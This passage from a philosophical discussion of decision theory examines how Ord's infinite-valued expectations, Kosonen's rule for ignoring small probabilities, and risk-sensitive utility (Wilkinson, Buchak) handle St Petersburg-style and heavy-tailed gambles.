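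For the St Petersburg game, Ord adds up the contributions to expected utility one utility level at a time, from lowest to highest. Counting outcomes worth up to 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 units gives running totals of 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 3. The total at level n is log₂ n rounded down, so the game is worth log₂ ω rounded down. This is infinite but far smaller than ω, and a 50% chance of playing is worth half as much. However, adding the contributions flip by flip gives 1 + 1 + 1 + …, or ω. Ord acknowledges that the two orders give incompatible answers, and he uses the order of utility levels.

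The method gives the Agnesi game a mean of zero. It gives the Aquila game a value of about (g − h)√ω, plus any ordinary benefit, which is enough to decide all five test cases. It favours Plan B over Plan A, and still does after the coin is added, because the value of a mixture is always the weighted average of the values of its parts. Heavier tails produce larger infinities. If a constant extinction risk is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum, Ord puts the expected time to extinction at around log ω years. Any ordinary chance of a value of √ω is better than a certainty of log ω. Any ordinary chance of an outcome worth ω, such as an endless good life, is better than any gamble whose outcomes are all finite.

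Some results depend on an ultrafilter, an extra convention about which positions in a sequence count. The running totals of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … are 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on. The sum is about ω/2 if the odd positions count and about −ω/2 if the even positions count. Ord treats a claim as settled only if it is true under every ultrafilter.

This leaves some easy comparisons unsettled. Suppose someone adds half a unit to every St Petersburg prize. When the count reaches level 8, the original game's total includes the prize of 8, but the improved game's total does not yet include the prize of 8.5. The improved game has the lower total at levels 4, 8, 16 and so on, but the higher total at the levels in between. Whether it is better depends on the convention, even though it pays more however the coin lands. Comparing quantiles avoids this, because it matches the prize of 8 with the prize of 8.5, but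 it violates independence. Ord also lists among his theory's limitations that it has no principled reason for measuring infinity by ω rather than by some other infinite number.

### Ignoring small probabilities

*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) begins with a story about the danger of taking every tiny chance seriously. Satan offers Pascal a coin flip. Heads will create a thousand googolplex happy planets, and tails will make everyone on Earth suffer terribly for fifty years. Satan will repeat the offer every fifty years, about 20 million times, but the chance that heads ever comes up is one in a googolplex. Pascal accepts because he maximizes expected utility, and this almost certainly condemns humanity to a billion years of torment.

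The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended ignoring outcomes whose probability is below some threshold. A person who does this treats the probability as zero when making decisions, but can still believe that the outcome is possible. With a threshold of one in a million, Pascal can turn Satan down, and only the first 19 prizes of the St Petersburg game count, so the game is worth 19 units.

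When we apply the rule to single outcomes, the result depends on how finely we divide them. Suppose an action has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a disaster this year. That is above the threshold, so the disaster counts. But if we treat a disaster on each day of the year as a separate outcome, each has a chance of about one in 36 million. That is below the threshold, so none of them counts, even though the action and its risks are the same.

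Tail discounting, one of several versions of the rule that Kosonen examines, ignores the best and worst ends of the whole distribution, so dividing an outcome into equally valuable parts makes no difference. It is like invariant value with ε fixed at the threshold instead of shrinking to zero. It gives an answer in all five test cases, but the answer can depend heavily on the threshold. For example, the campaign that makes a good future one part in ten billion more likely is worth about 0.0002 units with a threshold of one in a million, but 20 billion units with a threshold of 10^−20.

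The threshold matters so much because, as with Kokotajlo's funnel-shaped actions, the outcomes just inside it account for most of the expected value. For a gain with a tail exponent of 1/2, about 90 percent of the remaining expected value comes from outcomes whose chance of being matched or exceeded is between one and ten times the threshold. If the threshold is one in a million, these outcomes are worth between 10 billion and a trillion units.

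Ignoring small probabilities also violates independence. Suppose someone will receive a lottery ticket if a coin lands heads, and the ticket has a one-in-600,000 chance of winning an enormous prize. Before the flip, the chance of winning is one in 1.2 million, which is below the person's threshold, so they ignore the prize and would sell the ticket for a penny. If the coin lands heads, the chance is above the threshold, and they would pay a great deal to get the ticket back. A money pump is a series of trades that exploits such reversals to produce a sure loss. Kosonen considers the money pump based on independence a difficult challenge for this approach.

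Ignoring small probabilities also causes a problem for groups. If ten million people can each take an independent one-in-ten-million chance of preventing a catastrophe, they have about a 63 percent chance of preventing it together. Yet anyone who ignores probabilities below one in a million would disregard their own chance. Applying the threshold to the group's combined chance would avoid this, but it would then no longer apply to each person's own effect.

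### Attitudes to risk

The remaining approach keeps expected utility but lets utility grow more slowly than the value of the outcome. Wilkinson uses the square root as an example, with a minus sign for losses, and says that the Aquila game then has an expected utility of 0. This is a mistake, because the square root still grows too fast. Utility exceeds u when value exceeds u², and the chance of that is about g/√(u²) = g/u. The utilities therefore have a tail exponent of exactly 1 on both sides, and their expectation is undefined.

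More generally, if utility is |v|^c with the sign of v, its tail exponent is 1/(2c). The expectation is finite only if this exponent is greater than 1, so c must be below 1/2. Cube roots meet this condition, with a tail exponent of 1.5. Wilkinson's point holds with this correction, and the resulting utility function ranks the actions in all five cases. It does not need a highest or lowest value, so it is less extreme than a bounded utility function.

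The correction shows that the remedy works only if c is small enough for the heaviest possible tail. If some possible process has a tail exponent of 1/10, c must be below 1/10. Under the universal prior, the tail can be heavier than any power law, so no positive c is small enough.

A person who uses cube roots is quite cautious about gains. Starting from zero, they would prefer a sure gain of 1 unit to an even chance of 7, and they would prefer a 1 percent chance of a larger gain only if that gain exceeded a million units. Like someone with a bounded utility function, they take risks to avoid losses. Ordinary risk aversion would not help, because it gives large losses more weight, and the bad tail would then make the expected utility of every action minus infinity.

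Lara Buchak's theory, which reweights probabilities instead, faces the same difficulty. Squaring the probabilities of large gains raises a tail exponent of 1/2 to 1, which is still too low for a finite average, while cubing them raises it to 1.5, which is high enough. But a cautious person in her theory gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, so the losses' contribution remains infinite. Wilkinson describes a modified version that treats gains and losses separately and shrinks both tails, but notes that Buchak's supporters may find the change ad hoc.

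He has three further doubts about risk sensitivity. The required attitude has no independent justification and may not match anyone's own attitude to risk. It also seems wrong to base the attitude on the awkward gambles people happen to face, because simple cases are a better guide. Finally, several arguments, including a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, suggest that people who care about total welfare should be neutral about risk.

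For example, suppose one policy gives each of a thousand people 1 unit of welfare, and another gives each of them 2.2 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The cube root of total welfare is 10 under the first policy and averages about 6.5 under the second. Someone who ranks policies by the average cube root would therefore choose the first, although everyone's expected welfare is higher under the second, at 1.1 units.
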